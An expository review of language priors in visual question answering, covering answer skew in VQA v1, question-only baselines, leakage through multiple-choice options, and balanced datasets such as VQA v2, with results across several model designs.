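# Language priors in visual question answering across model families

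## Visual question answering and what a language prior is

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. A system receives a photograph and a question such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", "What color are her eyes?" or "Does it appear to be rainy?", and must return a short answer, such as a number, a color or "yes". Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) gave the task its usual form in *VQA*, where they released a dataset, now called VQA v1, of about 614,000 questions that online workers had written about roughly 205,000 photographs. Much of its appeal was that a single format tested recognition, counting and common sense, with answers short enough (89% are a single word) for a program to mark.

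For a large share of those questions, though, the wording alone predicts the answer well. A model can learn these patterns and score respectably while making little use of the picture. Researchers have found this in models of very different designs since 2015. They use the term "language prior" for the expectation that such a model relies on.

### The accuracy score

People disagree about pictures. One annotator writes "white" where another writes "tan" or "off-white", so Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers to every question, from ten different people, and gave partial credit. If $n_a$ annotators wrote the answer $a$, a system that answers $a$ scores

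$$\text{accuracy}(a)=\min\left(\frac{n_a}{3},\,1\right)$$

The official score averages this over the ten possible groups of nine annotators. Averaging makes machine scores comparable with human scores, since a person's answer can only be compared with the other nine. If three of the ten annotators wrote "white", seven of the groups contain all three of them, and "white" scores 1 in those groups. The other three groups each lack one of them, so "white" scores 2/3 there. The average is (7 × 1 + 3 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.9. An answer scores 0.3 if one person gave it, 0.6 if two did, and 1 if four or more did.

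This rule favors common answers. Kafle and Kanan (2016) calculated in their survey *Visual Question Answering* that "yes" is the majority answer to 58% of the yes/no questions in VQA v1, yet a system that always answers "yes" scores 71% on them. The extra points come from questions on which the annotators disagreed. For more than 13% of the yes/no questions, both "yes" and "no" have enough support to earn full marks. 50% is therefore the wrong baseline for yes/no questions. People who see the image score about 83% overall, so a score of 100% is out of reach.

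### The prior as a conditional distribution

$P(A)$ is how often each answer occurs in a dataset as a whole, and $P(A\mid Q)$ is how often it occurs for a particular question or question type. Question types group questions by their first few words, such as "how many". The language prior is $P(A\mid Q)$, which describes what answer to expect after reading the question and before seeing the image. A model has no direct access to this distribution, so explaining why it gave a certain answer depends on the estimate it forms during training.

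Balancing a dataset so that half the answers are "yes" and half are "no" does not remove the language prior. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in VQA v1, the answer is "yes" for 98% of questions that start with "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of questions that start with "Is the man standing". At those rates, a test with 284 clock questions and 716 standing questions would have about 500 "yes" answers and 500 "no" answers. But someone who never sees an image, and who answers "yes" to every clock question and "no" to every standing question, would get about 772 of the 1,000 right.

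In general, and with ordinary right-or-wrong marking, the best score that anyone can reach from the question alone is

$$\sum_q P(q)\,\max_a P(a\mid q)$$

Balancing $P(A)$ limits only a guesser who ignores both the question and the image. This sum can still be close to 1. To lower it, a dataset has to vary the answers to each question separately. *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) had already set that requirement for yes/no questions about clip-art scenes. VQA v2, the 2017 successor to VQA v1, extends it to photographs by pairing most questions with two similar images that have different answers.

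A prior is no fault in itself. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(A\mid Q,I)\;\propto\;P(I\mid A,Q)\,P(A\mid Q)$$

where $I$ is the image, so an ideal answerer also starts from the language prior and lets the picture correct it. If the photograph is dark and the banana barely visible, "yellow" is the sensible answer. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, make a related distinction between "good" language context, as when the words "what color" narrow the possible answers to colors, and "bad" language bias, as when a model binds bananas to yellow whatever the picture contains. They also concede that methods struggle to pull the two apart. The trouble starts when the prior overrides clear visual evidence, or when readers of a leaderboard take a score that comes mostly from $P(A\mid Q)$ as a measure of sight.

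### Skewed answers, and how annotators produced them

The most direct source of a language prior is the skew of answers within a dataset. VQA v1 has plenty of it:

| Question | Usual answer | How often it is right | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What sport is …" | "tennis" | 41% | Goyal and colleagues |
| "How many …" | "2" | 39% | Goyal and colleagues |
| "What color are the …" | "white" | 23% | Zhang and colleagues |
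| "Do you see a …" | "yes" | 87% (VQA accuracy) | Goyal and colleagues |
| "What color are the trees?" | "green" | 70 of 73 questions | Kafle and Kanan |

Tennis's 41% share is larger than its share of sport in the world, partly because of which photographs went into the collection and partly because of how the questions were written. Agrawal and colleagues showed each worker an image and asked for a question that would "stump" an imaginary smart robot but that any human could easily answer while looking at the scene. They told the workers to ask only questions that require the image, and showed them the earlier questions about the same image to keep the new ones varied.

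These precautions work on one image at a time, and the skew arises across images. A worker who has a photograph in view asks about what is in it. As Goyal and colleagues point out, people ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" only of pictures that contain a clock tower. Each such question does need its image if one wants to be certain, but over the whole dataset the answers pile up on "yes", and no single worker was in a position to notice. The literature calls this visual priming bias. In symbols,

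$$P(A\mid Q)=\sum_I P(A\mid Q,I)\,P(I\mid Q)$$

People chose each question after seeing the image, so the question itself is evidence about what the image contains. If questions were paired with images at random, $P(I\mid Q)$ would equal $P(I)$, and the share of "yes" answers to "Is there a clock tower?" would equal the share of photographs that contain one, which is tiny.

A question can also be evidence that the answer is "no". In the clip-art part of the dataset, Zhang and colleagues found 22 questions that begin "are there leaves on", and answering "no" to all of them scores 98%. Many of the scenes contain trees with leaves, but people mostly ask about leaves when the trees are bare. Other regularities come from how the scenes were made. For example, the answer to "is it raining?" is always "no" because the clip-art library contains no rain.

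### Regularities of the world

Most bananas are yellow and most trees are green. A language prior based on such facts would persist even in a perfectly representative sample of photographs. Goyal and colleagues encountered this when they asked workers to pick, from 24 similar pictures, one that would change the answer to a question. Workers often could not find one for questions such as "What color is the banana?"

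People's accuracy without the image gives a rough idea of how many questions this kind of knowledge can answer. In an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, human subjects who read only the question were right 41% of the time overall, 68% on yes/no questions and 21% on questions that needed neither a yes/no answer nor a number. Their guesses also followed a different distribution from the answers people gave when they could see the image. Models trained on only the questions and answers score several points higher. These models have learned from the dataset how often "tennis" is right, while the human subjects had only common sense. The comparison is loose because the subjects had no practice with the dataset, but it suggests that common sense accounts for only part of what such models exploit.

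Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that the same division holds for newer benchmarks. They separate statistical shortcuts, which a model can learn from a benchmark's own questions and answers, from knowledge-based ones, which a language model learns from its training on text. For example, knowing that most refrigerators are about the same height helps a model answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" On VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos, over half of the counting answers are "2". In CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve them.

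To distinguish the two kinds of shortcut, Brown and colleagues trained a text-only language model on part of each benchmark's text and tested it on the rest. Training raised the model's score on VSI-Bench by 17.9 points, which indicates a statistical shortcut. On MMMU, which requires much specialist knowledge, training added nothing by the same measure and about 5 points by plain accuracy. Yet GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without any images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from pretraining, which seems the most likely explanation, though the two results come from different models.

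### Clues in the wording and in the answer options

Two questions can ask for the same fact but reveal different amounts about the answer. Kafle and Kanan tested this on the winning entry of the 2016 VQA Challenge, using 5,237 questions about seven common sports, each asked in three phrasings. The system was right 33.6% of the time with "What are they doing?", 78% with "What are they playing?" and 86.4% with "What sport are they playing?" Part of the gap may come from ambiguity, because "What are they doing?" has more than one reasonable answer and the test counted the name of a sport as correct. The rise from 78% to 86.4% is harder to explain that way, since "playing" already implies a game.

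In multiple-choice tests, a model can also exploit the answer options. Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), in *Being Negative but Constructively*, trained a small network on the options alone, without the question or image, using Visual7W, a dataset with four options per question. It chose correctly 52.9% of the time, where chance is 25%. It could do this because annotators wrote the wrong options from the question and the right answer, and reused phrases that are right answers elsewhere less often than chance would predict: a typical correct answer appeared as a wrong option 7.2 times, compared with an expected 10.7. Scoring each option only by how often it had been right or wrong in training gave 48.7% accuracy. These results don't measure $P(A\mid Q)$, because the question plays no part. For multiple-choice tests, the prior has to include the options too, as $P(A\mid Q,\text{options})$.

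### The model families

The studies of language priors span about a decade and cover six broad model designs. The earliest design joins a convolutional network, which turns an image into a list of numerical features, to a recurrent network, which reads the question word by word and keeps a running summary. In the version that Agrawal and colleagues released with VQA v1, the image features and the question summary are each converted to a vector of 1,024 numbers. The model multiplies the two vectors element by element, and a small classifier picks one of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data. Those answers cover about 83% of all the answers people gave, and the model cannot give a rarer one even when the picture clearly shows it.

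Attention models keep a separate set of features for each region of the image and use the question to weight the regions. *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* (2015), by Yang, He and colleagues, divides the image into a grid of 14 by 14 regions. The model weights each region according to the question, adds up the weighted features, and uses the refined result to weight the regions again. Later attention models also apply attention to the words of the question.

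Bilinear pooling combines the image and question vectors with an outer product, which multiplies every image feature by every question feature, whereas element-wise multiplication pairs each image feature only with the question feature in the same position. The outer product of two vectors of 2,000 numbers would have four million entries, so *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding* (2016) approximates it with a shorter vector. This design won the 2016 challenge, and Kafle and Kanan tested it with their three phrasings.

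Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) proposed neural module networks in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*. These models assemble a network for each question from reusable modules. For "What color is the tie?", a parser breaks up the question, one module finds the tie, and another describes the color at that location. In principle, this design links the answer most closely to the image, because the question mainly determines how the modules are arranged.

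Pretrained transformers arrived around 2019. A transformer processes a sequence by letting each element draw on all the others, and a pretrained one learns general links between images and sentences before learning VQA. The usual example is *LXMERT* (2019), which has three encoders. According to *Interpretable Neural Computation for Real-World Compositional Visual Question Answering* (2020), one handles the image as a sequence of objects, another handles the sentence as a sequence of words, and the third relates the two.

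Current vision-language models (VLMs) are general-purpose systems that can answer questions about images. According to *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026), recent designs have converged on one layout, in which a pretrained vision encoder feeds a pretrained large language model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes the steps. The encoder turns the image into a series of patch vectors, and a small network called a projector maps each vector into the space the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the mapped vectors and the question as if both were text, and writes its answer word by word rather than choosing from a fixed list.

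According to the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the vision encoder holds a fairly small share of a VLM's parameters. Most of the rest belong to a language model that learned what usually follows a question like "What color is the banana?" before it received any images. The VLM's language prior therefore comes from both pretraining text and any later question-answering data, and rebalancing a VQA dataset affects only the second source.

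## Models trained without the image

Researchers train a question-only model to find out how well a benchmark's text predicts its answers. They fit the model to the questions and answers without the images and test it as usual, so its score must come from the text. Most results in this section involve systems built between 2015 and 2018, so they are better evidence about the datasets than about current models.

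### The first results, on DAQUAR

In *Ask Your Neurons*, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015) published one of the earliest comparisons between models trained with and without images. They used DAQUAR, a set of 12,468 question-answer pairs about photographs of indoor scenes. Their model fed image features and the words of the question into one recurrent network, which generated the answer. The best version scored 19.43% on the test questions, and the best version without the image scored 17.15%.

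People who could see the photographs scored 50.20%, so the images contained far more useful information than the model was extracting. People who read only the questions scored more than nine points below the question-only model on either of the two figures reported for them. Malinowski and colleagues give 7.86% in the text and 7.34% in the results table. The table lists 7.86% as the score of an older, rule-based system, so the figure in the text looks like a copying error. Differences in word choice don't fully explain the gap. Under a more lenient measure, which gives credit for near-synonyms such as "carton" and "box", the model scored 22.80% and the people who read only the questions scored 13.17%.

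A longer version of the study, by Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2016), includes baselines that help explain the neural network's 17.15%. Answering "2" to every question scored 4.97%. Giving the most common answer for each of five broad question types scored 11.35%. A look-up table that stored every training question with its most frequent answer scored 15.44%, less than two points below the neural network, even though it returned nothing unless a test question matched a stored one word for word (apart from articles such as "the").

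One of the network's mistakes shows the same kind of memorization. It answered "6" to "How many burner knobs are there?" because the training data included the same question about a different photograph, with "6" as its only answer. The version with the image correctly answered "4".

DAQUAR also has a reduced test set of 297 questions about 25 images. On this set, one version of the model scored higher without the image (32.32%) than with it (29.27%), while another scored higher with it (34.68% against 31.65%). Each difference is about nine questions, so neither is strong evidence.

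### Climbing the ladder on VQA v1

VQA v1 is large enough for much firmer comparisons. Agrawal and colleagues tested a series of increasingly capable answering methods on it, and the table shows each method's accuracy (in percent) for free-form answers. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a common type of recurrent network, and the "deeper" LSTM has two layers.

| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
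|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Most common answer per question type | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
| Bag of words, question only | 48.09 | 75.66 | 36.70 | 27.14 |
| Deeper LSTM, question only | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Deeper LSTM with the image | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |
| People, question only | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
| People with the image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

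The human scores come from the test-standard part of the test data rather than test-dev. This matters little, since the deeper LSTM with the image scored 58.16% on test-standard.

Giving a fixed answer for each question type scores almost eight points higher than always answering "yes". Nearly all of that gain comes from questions that don't have a yes/no answer. On number questions, it scores 35.77%, and none of these models does much better. The best model given the image scores only a point more.

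The next step up is a bag-of-words model, which records which of the 1,000 most common question words occur. It ignores their order, except that it also records common words in the first three positions. Accuracy on "other" questions rises from 9.38% to 27.14%, probably because content words narrow down the answers. "What color is the" allows many answers, and adding "banana" leaves fewer.

Early question-only models got most of their usable information from which words appeared in the question, and reading those words in order added little. The deeper LSTM gained 2.3 points over the bag of words. Malinowski and colleagues found even smaller differences among four ways of encoding the question. On the VQA v1 validation set, all four question-only models scored between 47.4% and 48.6%.

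Adding the image raises the deeper LSTM's score by 7.4 points and people's by 42.5 points. The model gains about two points on yes/no questions, two on number questions and 13 on "other" questions. About 38% of the dataset's questions are yes/no and 12% ask for a number, so the "other" questions account for roughly six of the seven points the model gains.

A model given only the image did even worse than one given only the question. It scored 28.13%, slightly below always answering "yes".

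### Where the image helped

Agrawal and colleagues also broke down the results of their simpler bag-of-words model by question type. In a separate experiment, they replaced the image features with a human-written caption.

| Question type | Question only | With image features | With a caption | People with the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "what sport" | 37.96 | 81.12 | 93.87 | 95.59 |
| "what animal" | 23.12 | 59.70 | 71.02 | 92.51 |
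| "what color" | 33.37 | 43.53 | 48.61 | 86.06 |
| "how many" | 43.78 | 40.33 | 47.52 | 86.32 |
| "is there" | 86.50 | 86.37 | 85.88 | 96.43 |

Adding image features more than doubles accuracy on questions about sports and animals, slightly reduces it on counting questions, and makes no real difference on "is there" questions. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the features describe the scene as a whole. Such features can distinguish a tennis court from a ski slope but are poorly suited to counting people.

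The caption results suggest that weak image features were part of the problem. A caption contains much less information than the photograph it describes, yet it helped the model more on four of these five question types, including counting. The comparison isn't exact, because the caption model used less training data and a different test split. Still, an image may fail to improve a model's score because the model extracts too little from it, rather than because the question alone determines the answer.

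The high frequency of "tennis" as an answer in the dataset helps explain why people without the image were right on only 17.86% of the "what sport" questions, compared with 37.96% for the question-only model.

### Leaks through the answer options

The multiple-choice version of VQA v1 has 18 options per question, and Agrawal and colleagues tried to choose options that would not give away the answer. Some of the wrong options came from people who had guessed the answer without seeing the image. The options also always included the ten most popular answers in the dataset, so that the presence of "yes" and "no" would not reveal a yes/no question. The deeper LSTM still scored 55.88% without the image and 62.70% with it.

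The leak is worse in Visual7W, where a model can do well from the answer options alone. In *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016) trained a small network to predict whether an answer was correct for a given image and question. At test time, the network scored each option separately and chose the one with the highest score. They then retrained it without parts of the input.

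Given only the answer options, the network was right 52.9% of the time, slightly more often than an earlier recurrent model that received both the image and the question (52.1%). With the question added, it reached 58.5%, which beat an attention model that had the image (55.6%). With the image as well, it scored 67.1%, the best published result on the dataset at the time.

Adding the image raised accuracy only from 55% to 56% on counting questions and from 64% to 68% on "why" questions. It helped much more on questions about what someone was doing, where accuracy rose from 63% to 77%.

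Chao and colleagues drew up three rules for writing better wrong options:

- They should be plausible to someone who has only the question. "Blue" is a poor wrong answer to "What vehicle is pictured?"
- Each should serve as a right answer about as often as it serves as a wrong one, so that a model can't learn to recognize typical wrong answers.
- They should be plausible to someone who has only the image. If the picture shows a train and no other vehicle, "airplane" is easy to rule out without reading the question.

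A wrong option can rarely satisfy both the first and third rules, because anything that fits both the question and the image is usually correct. Chao and colleagues therefore gave each question two sets of three wrong options. One set came from the right answers to similar questions about other images, and the other from the right answers to other questions about the same image. This also satisfied the second rule, because every wrong option was a right answer elsewhere. An automatic filter removed options too close in meaning to the correct answer.

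A network like that of Jabri and colleagues was retrained on the rebuilt version of Visual7W, and people were also tested on the original. The rebuilt version has seven options per question, which lowers chance accuracy from 25% to 14.3%.

| Input | Model, original options | Model, rebuilt options | People, original options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9 | 17.7 | not tested |
| Question and options | 58.2 | 37.8 | 36.4 |
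| Image and options | 62.4 | 23.6 | 75.3 |
| All three | 65.7 | 52.0 | 88.4 |

The options-only score falls almost to chance on the rebuilt questions. People with full information still score 84.1%, so the new options did not make most of the questions unanswerable. On the original test, people who saw the image and the options but not the question were right three times out of four. The annotators had written the wrong options without looking at the photographs, and many of those options described things that weren't there.

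Both sets of wrong options are necessary. When Chao and colleagues took wrong options only from answers to other questions about the same image, a model given only the question and options scored 84.1%, and adding the image did not improve the score. The question was enough to rule out options that answered something else.

The method had less effect on VQA v1. Without the image, the model scored 58.0% on the original options and 54.4% on the rebuilt ones; with the image, it scored 64.6% and 63.7%. Chao and colleagues attribute this to the many yes/no questions, for which the only valid wrong answer to "yes" is "no". Better options can't remove the language prior if "yes" is the more common answer to a question.

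### Embodied question answering

In embodied question answering, an agent starts somewhere in a simulated environment and has to move around to find the answer. A question-only model answers without moving. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) found that simple question-only models outperformed or came close to the existing methods on the EmbodiedQA benchmark. *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) examined the same issue in both navigation and question answering, using models with a single type of input.

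*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) compares methods on both answering and navigation. On the first version of the dataset, the question-only bag-of-words model had the highest answer accuracy, although its navigation was random. The paper treats the other agents' better navigation as a reason to trust their answers more. This argument is weak because an agent could use what it sees to reach the right room and still answer from the wording of the question. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that the agents could navigate to some extent but made no convincing use of their visual input when answering. That fits the scores better, because visual input brought no clear gain in answer accuracy.

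Researchers still use text-only controls for this task, but these controls don't always measure the same thing. In *Answering Without Arriving* (2026), the "blind" condition gives the model the name of the target's room as well as the question. A kitchen and a bathroom suggest different answers, so a score from this condition is not comparable with one from the question alone.

### How to interpret a question-only score

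A question-only score is a lower bound on how well the text predicts the answers, because real models fall short of the best possible guesser by an unknown amount. On VQA v1, choosing the most common answer for each question type scores 37.54%, but the deeper LSTM reaches 50.39%, also without the image. A low score from a weak question-only model is therefore poor evidence that a dataset is free of language priors.

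The score of a model trained without the image describes the dataset and its marking scheme, not how a separate model behaves when it has the image. Scores of 50.39 without the image and 57.75 with it therefore don't show that the full model gets 87% (50.39/57.75) of its correct answers from the question.

Suppose a question-only model is right on 50 out of 100 questions and a model with the image is right on 58. They could share as many as 50 correct answers or as few as 8. Even on the shared answers, the model with the image may have used it, since recognizing a yellow banana and guessing "yellow" lead to the same answer. The example outputs from DAQUAR include disagreements in both directions. The model with the image got the burner knobs right, but it called a white towel brown, while the question-only model correctly answered "white".

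If a model trained with the images scores higher than an otherwise similar model trained without them, that is evidence that it uses the images for something. The size of the difference is harder to interpret because it depends on several things besides the model's reliance on the language prior.

How much a model gains from the image depends partly on the test. In the Visual7W experiments of Chao and colleagues, adding the image to the question and answer options raised the score by 7.5 points with the original options and by 14.2 points with the rebuilt ones. The photographs, questions and network design were the same in both cases.

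Whether adding the image appears to help can also depend on technical details of training. Malinowski and colleagues' bag-of-words model scored 48.13% on VQA v1 without the image. When they added image features to the question features without rescaling them, accuracy dropped to 40.67%. When they rescaled each image vector to the same length, it rose to 53.27%.

So a small gap between the two scores has at least three possible explanations: the model ignores the image, it uses the image badly, or the questions don't need it. To distinguish these, researchers have to change the image, or the relation between questions and answers, and see how the model's answers change. Question-only models are still a useful control in such work, and researchers have since trained them on VQA v2, on VQA-CP (which changes the answer frequencies between training and test) and, in 2026, on questions about radiology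 images.

### Is the prior sound knowledge?

Some of what a question-only model learns is true and useful. Malinowski and colleagues defend their model's guesses partly on these grounds. The model had learned that tea kettles sit on stoves, cabinets are usually brown and chairs stand in front of tables, which they regard as a form of common sense similar to what people use when they guess. Jabri and colleagues make a similar point about "why" questions. People don't need a photograph to work out that the ground is more likely to be white because of snow than sand.

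The defense holds for part of the prior. Malinowski and colleagues themselves give the counterexample of answering "11" to "How many bottles are on the desk?", which has little to do with common sense. Human guessers, who rely on common sense, also did much worse than the model on the original Visual7W, as they had on VQA v1. Given only the question and options, they beat chance by 11 points, while the model beat it by 33.

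Training on one dataset and testing on another also helps separate general knowledge from the quirks of a single dataset. Jabri and colleagues trained their network on VQA v1 and tested it on Visual7W. With the question and options but no image, it scored 41.1%, compared with 58.5% after training on Visual7W itself. Chance is 25%, so about half of the advantage over chance carried over. On "when" questions little of it did, as accuracy fell from 76.8% to 32.9%. The estimate of half is rough because the two datasets build their wrong options differently, which makes transfer harder, but draw their photographs from the same collection, which makes it easier.

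If the whole prior were sound knowledge, a model could be excused for relying on it, but the benchmark would still be flawed. A question that people can answer from general knowledge doesn't test whether a model can see, and a benchmark with many such questions can rank models in the wrong order. Jabri and colleagues report that this happened in some of their experiments, where a model that seemed better scored lower because it had captured the dataset's biases less well.

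## The same question asked of different images

Researchers can test whether a model uses the image by asking it the same question about different images and checking whether its answer changes.

The simplest measure is how often a model's answer stays the same when the image changes. It doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it can't distinguish a model that ignores the image from one that correctly gives the same answer twice. A stricter test asks the question of two images with different right answers and gives credit only if the model gets both right.

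### Three models and 263 questions

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, tested three models trained on VQA v1: the LSTM model released with the dataset, which has no attention; a co-attention model, which weights question words as well as image regions; and the bilinear pooling model.

One study took the 263 questions that occur with at least 25 images in the validation set and recorded how often each model repeated an answer across images. A separate experiment gave the models the image with only the beginning of the question, then added words from left to right. All figures in the table are percentages.

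| Model | Accuracy | Questions with one answer for at least half the images | Answers already settled after half the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with the image | 54.13 | 56 | 40 |
| Co-attention | 57.02 | 42 | 49 |
| Bilinear pooling | 60.36 | 40 | 45 |

A model can give the same answer for many images and still be right, so the figures for repeated answers are not error rates. Because of visual priming bias, the images paired with "What covers the ground?" mostly show snow, and a model that always answers "snow" is usually right. Agrawal and colleagues measured accuracy on the questions for which a model gave one answer to between 50% and 55% of the images. It was 56% for the LSTM model, 60% for co-attention and 73% for bilinear pooling, each higher than the model's overall average.

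The differences between the models are more informative. All three received the same questions and images, so the data alone can't explain why the LSTM model repeated its answers on many more questions than the other two. The co-attention and bilinear pooling models differ by only about five questions. The co-attention model repeated its answers less than the LSTM model on number questions but more on yes/no questions, so attention didn't help on every type of question.

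The results for partial questions are weaker evidence of a language prior, because the models had the image throughout and "What sport is" may be enough for a model to name the sport in a photograph. Some examples do look like guesses from the wording, though. For "How many different directions are the benches facing?", the LSTM model's answer was "2" from the words "How many" onward, while the most common human answer was "3". The model still scored 90% on this question, so three of the ten annotators had also written "2".

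A more direct comparison replaced either the image or the question with an average over many examples. For the LSTM and co-attention models, restoring the real question changed about 40% more answers than restoring the real image.

The models also had trouble with answers that differed from those they had learned for similar examples. For example, the LSTM model gave the wrong color for some green safety cones; the cones in the most similar training examples were orange. Agrawal and colleagues measured how far each correct answer was in meaning from the answers to similar training examples. Accuracy fell as this distance grew, with a correlation of −0.62 for the LSTM and co-attention models and −0.47 for bilinear pooling.

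They add that such behavior is in some sense "correct", since the training objective rewards a model for matching the statistics of its dataset. On that view, changing the dataset is an obvious step.

*Adapt or Calibrate?*, a 2026 paper on medical VQA, uses a version of the repeated-answer measure that avoids the snow problem. It replaces each medical image with three everyday photographs in turn, and calls an answer image-invariant if its full text stays the same for all three. A model that gives the same medical answer for three unrelated photographs can't be basing that answer on what they show.

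### Balancing clip-art scenes

Clip art makes it easy to produce two similar images for which the same question has opposite answers. Zhang and colleagues showed workers a scene and a yes/no question and asked them to change the scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky.

Workers tried to alter 17,760 clip-art scenes so that the answer to a question about each would reverse. They reported that they could not do this for 2,137 scenes, usually because the clip-art library lacked something they needed. New annotators then answered the questions about the altered test scenes, and their majority answer sometimes differed from the one the worker had intended. In the balanced test set, 20.48% still had no partner with the opposite answer, compared with 92.65% of the original test set.

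Zhang and colleagues trained three models on the original and the balanced data. One had only the question, one had features of the whole scene, and one had features focused on the objects mentioned in the question. The first three numeric columns show the usual VQA accuracy. The last two show the percentage of pairs in which the model answered correctly for both scenes.

| Model | Original training, original test | Original training, balanced test | Balanced training, balanced test | Both scenes right, original training | Both scenes right, balanced training |
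|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 78.90 | 65.98 | 63.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole scene | 78.49 | 65.89 | 71.03 | 3.20 | 23.13 |
| Relevant objects | 79.20 | 68.08 | 74.65 | 9.84 | 34.73 |

On the original test, the three models score within a point of each other, so a reader can't tell from these scores which one had no image. Their pair scores differ clearly. The whole-scene model, when trained on the original data, almost never got both scenes in a pair right.

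A little algebra explains why pair scores are so much more revealing. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for one scene and "no" for the other. Let $r$ be the share of pairs where the model is right about both, $w$ the share where it is wrong about both, and $s$ the share where it repeats its answer and is therefore right about exactly one. With ordinary right-or-wrong marking, accuracy on single scenes is

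$$r+\frac{s}{2}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{r-w}{2}$$

since $r+w+s=1$. A question-only model has $r=w=0$ and scores 50% on single scenes. Someone who flips a coin for each scene has $r=w=0.25$ and also scores 50%. Only the pair score distinguishes them, at 0% and 25%. As *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) notes, pair accuracy is the only measure on this dataset that gives question-only models no credit at all.

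A pair score of 23.13% is therefore compatible with some use of the image, even though it is slightly below the coin flipper's. It means the model still gives the same answer for both images in many pairs.

Balanced training lowered scores on the original test, from 79.20% to 72.80% for the relevant-objects model and from 78.90% to 60.80% for the question-only model. Models score higher on the original test if they have learned its skew, which the balanced training data no longer contain.

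### Building VQA v2

In 2016, nobody could easily edit a photograph so that the answer to a question changed. Goyal and colleagues instead searched for a suitable second photograph among those already in the collection, in four steps:

1. They represented each photograph by its features from a convolutional network called VGGNet, and found the 24 photographs with the most similar features.
2. A worker saw these 24 photographs along with the original question and answer, and picked one for which the question made sense but the answer was different. "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if the new photograph shows a woman.
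3. If none of the 24 would do, the worker chose "not possible".
4. Ten other workers answered the question about the chosen photograph, and their most common answer became its new answer.

Workers chose "not possible" for 22% of the questions, about 135,000. Some of these questions were about an object too small to influence the search for similar photographs, so the results didn't contain it. Others had almost no alternative answer. A larger selection would have helped in some cases, but the collection probably has no photograph for which the answer to "Is the woman flying?" is "yes".

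For about 9% of the questions, the ten new annotators' most common answer was the same as the original answer, because people disagreed or the worker had made a mistake. The final dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as VQA v1.

To measure the change in balance, Goyal and colleagues used the entropy of the answers within each question type $t$, averaged according to how common each type is:

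$$H(A\mid T)=-\sum_t P(t)\sum_a P(a\mid t)\log P(a\mid t)$$

Entropy is zero if a question type always has the same answer, and it rises as the answers become more evenly spread. If 87% of the answers to a yes/no question type are "yes", its entropy is about 0.56 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. Average entropy across all question types rose by 56% from VQA v1 to VQA v2. Answers to yes/no questions became much more even, and "tennis" and "baseball" became less dominant among the sports answers.

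### Almost equal falls across designs

Goyal and colleagues then took models trained on VQA v1, tested them on the balanced validation set, and retrained them on balanced data. The full balanced training set is about twice the size of the original, so they also used a version cut to roughly the original size. The co-attention and bilinear pooling models have the same designs as those in the 2016 behavior study.

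| Model | Original training, original test | Original training, balanced test | Fall | Balanced training, same size, balanced test | Balanced training, full size, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 6.81 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
| LSTM with the image | 54.40 | 47.56 | 6.84 | 49.23 | 51.62 |
| Co-attention | 57.09 | 50.31 | 6.78 | 51.88 | 54.57 |
| Bilinear pooling | 60.36 | 54.22 | 6.14 | 56.08 | 59.14 |

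Accuracy fell by almost equal amounts, from 6.1 to 6.8 points, even though the models differ greatly in design and one of them receives no image. Attention raised accuracy on both tests but barely reduced the co-attention model's drop.

These figures understate the effect, because the balanced test still contains all the original images. Only about 93,000 of its 214,000 image-question pairs are new, and a model's answers to the old ones don't change. An overall fall of 6 to 7 points therefore means accuracy was about 14 to 16 points lower on the new images than on the originals.

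Part of that difference could come from harder images rather than from language priors. The workers picked each new photograph from those with VGGNet features most similar to the original's. The LSTM and co-attention models also use VGGNet features, so the paired images are probably especially hard for them to tell apart. Bilinear pooling uses a different and stronger image network, which may be one reason for its slightly smaller fall. But visual difficulty can't explain why the question-only model fell just as much as the others. Most likely, all four models had learned much the same skew from the training data.

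When retrained on balanced data with the same number of examples, the three models that use the image gained 1.6 to 1.9 points, while the question-only model gained less than 0.1. Training on the full-size dataset added another 2.4 to 3.1 points for the models that use the image and 1.5 for the question-only model. This further gain may come simply from having more examples.

The effects were largest on yes/no questions, where co-attention fell by 12.4 points and bilinear pooling by 10.8, compared with 2.7 to 3.6 points on number and "other" questions. The two models were only 1.2 points apart on yes/no questions in the original test, but after full-size balanced training they were 5.6 points apart on the balanced test (77.37% against 71.80%). This fits Goyal and colleagues' argument that language priors had made quite different models look equally good.

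After training on the original data, the co-attention model gave identical answers for 59.9% of image pairs and answered correctly for both images in 13.5%. Training on balanced data reduced identical answers to 49.4% and raised the share with both correct to 17.7%. The share of pairs with different answers therefore rose by 10.5 points, but the share with both answers correct rose by only 4.2 points.

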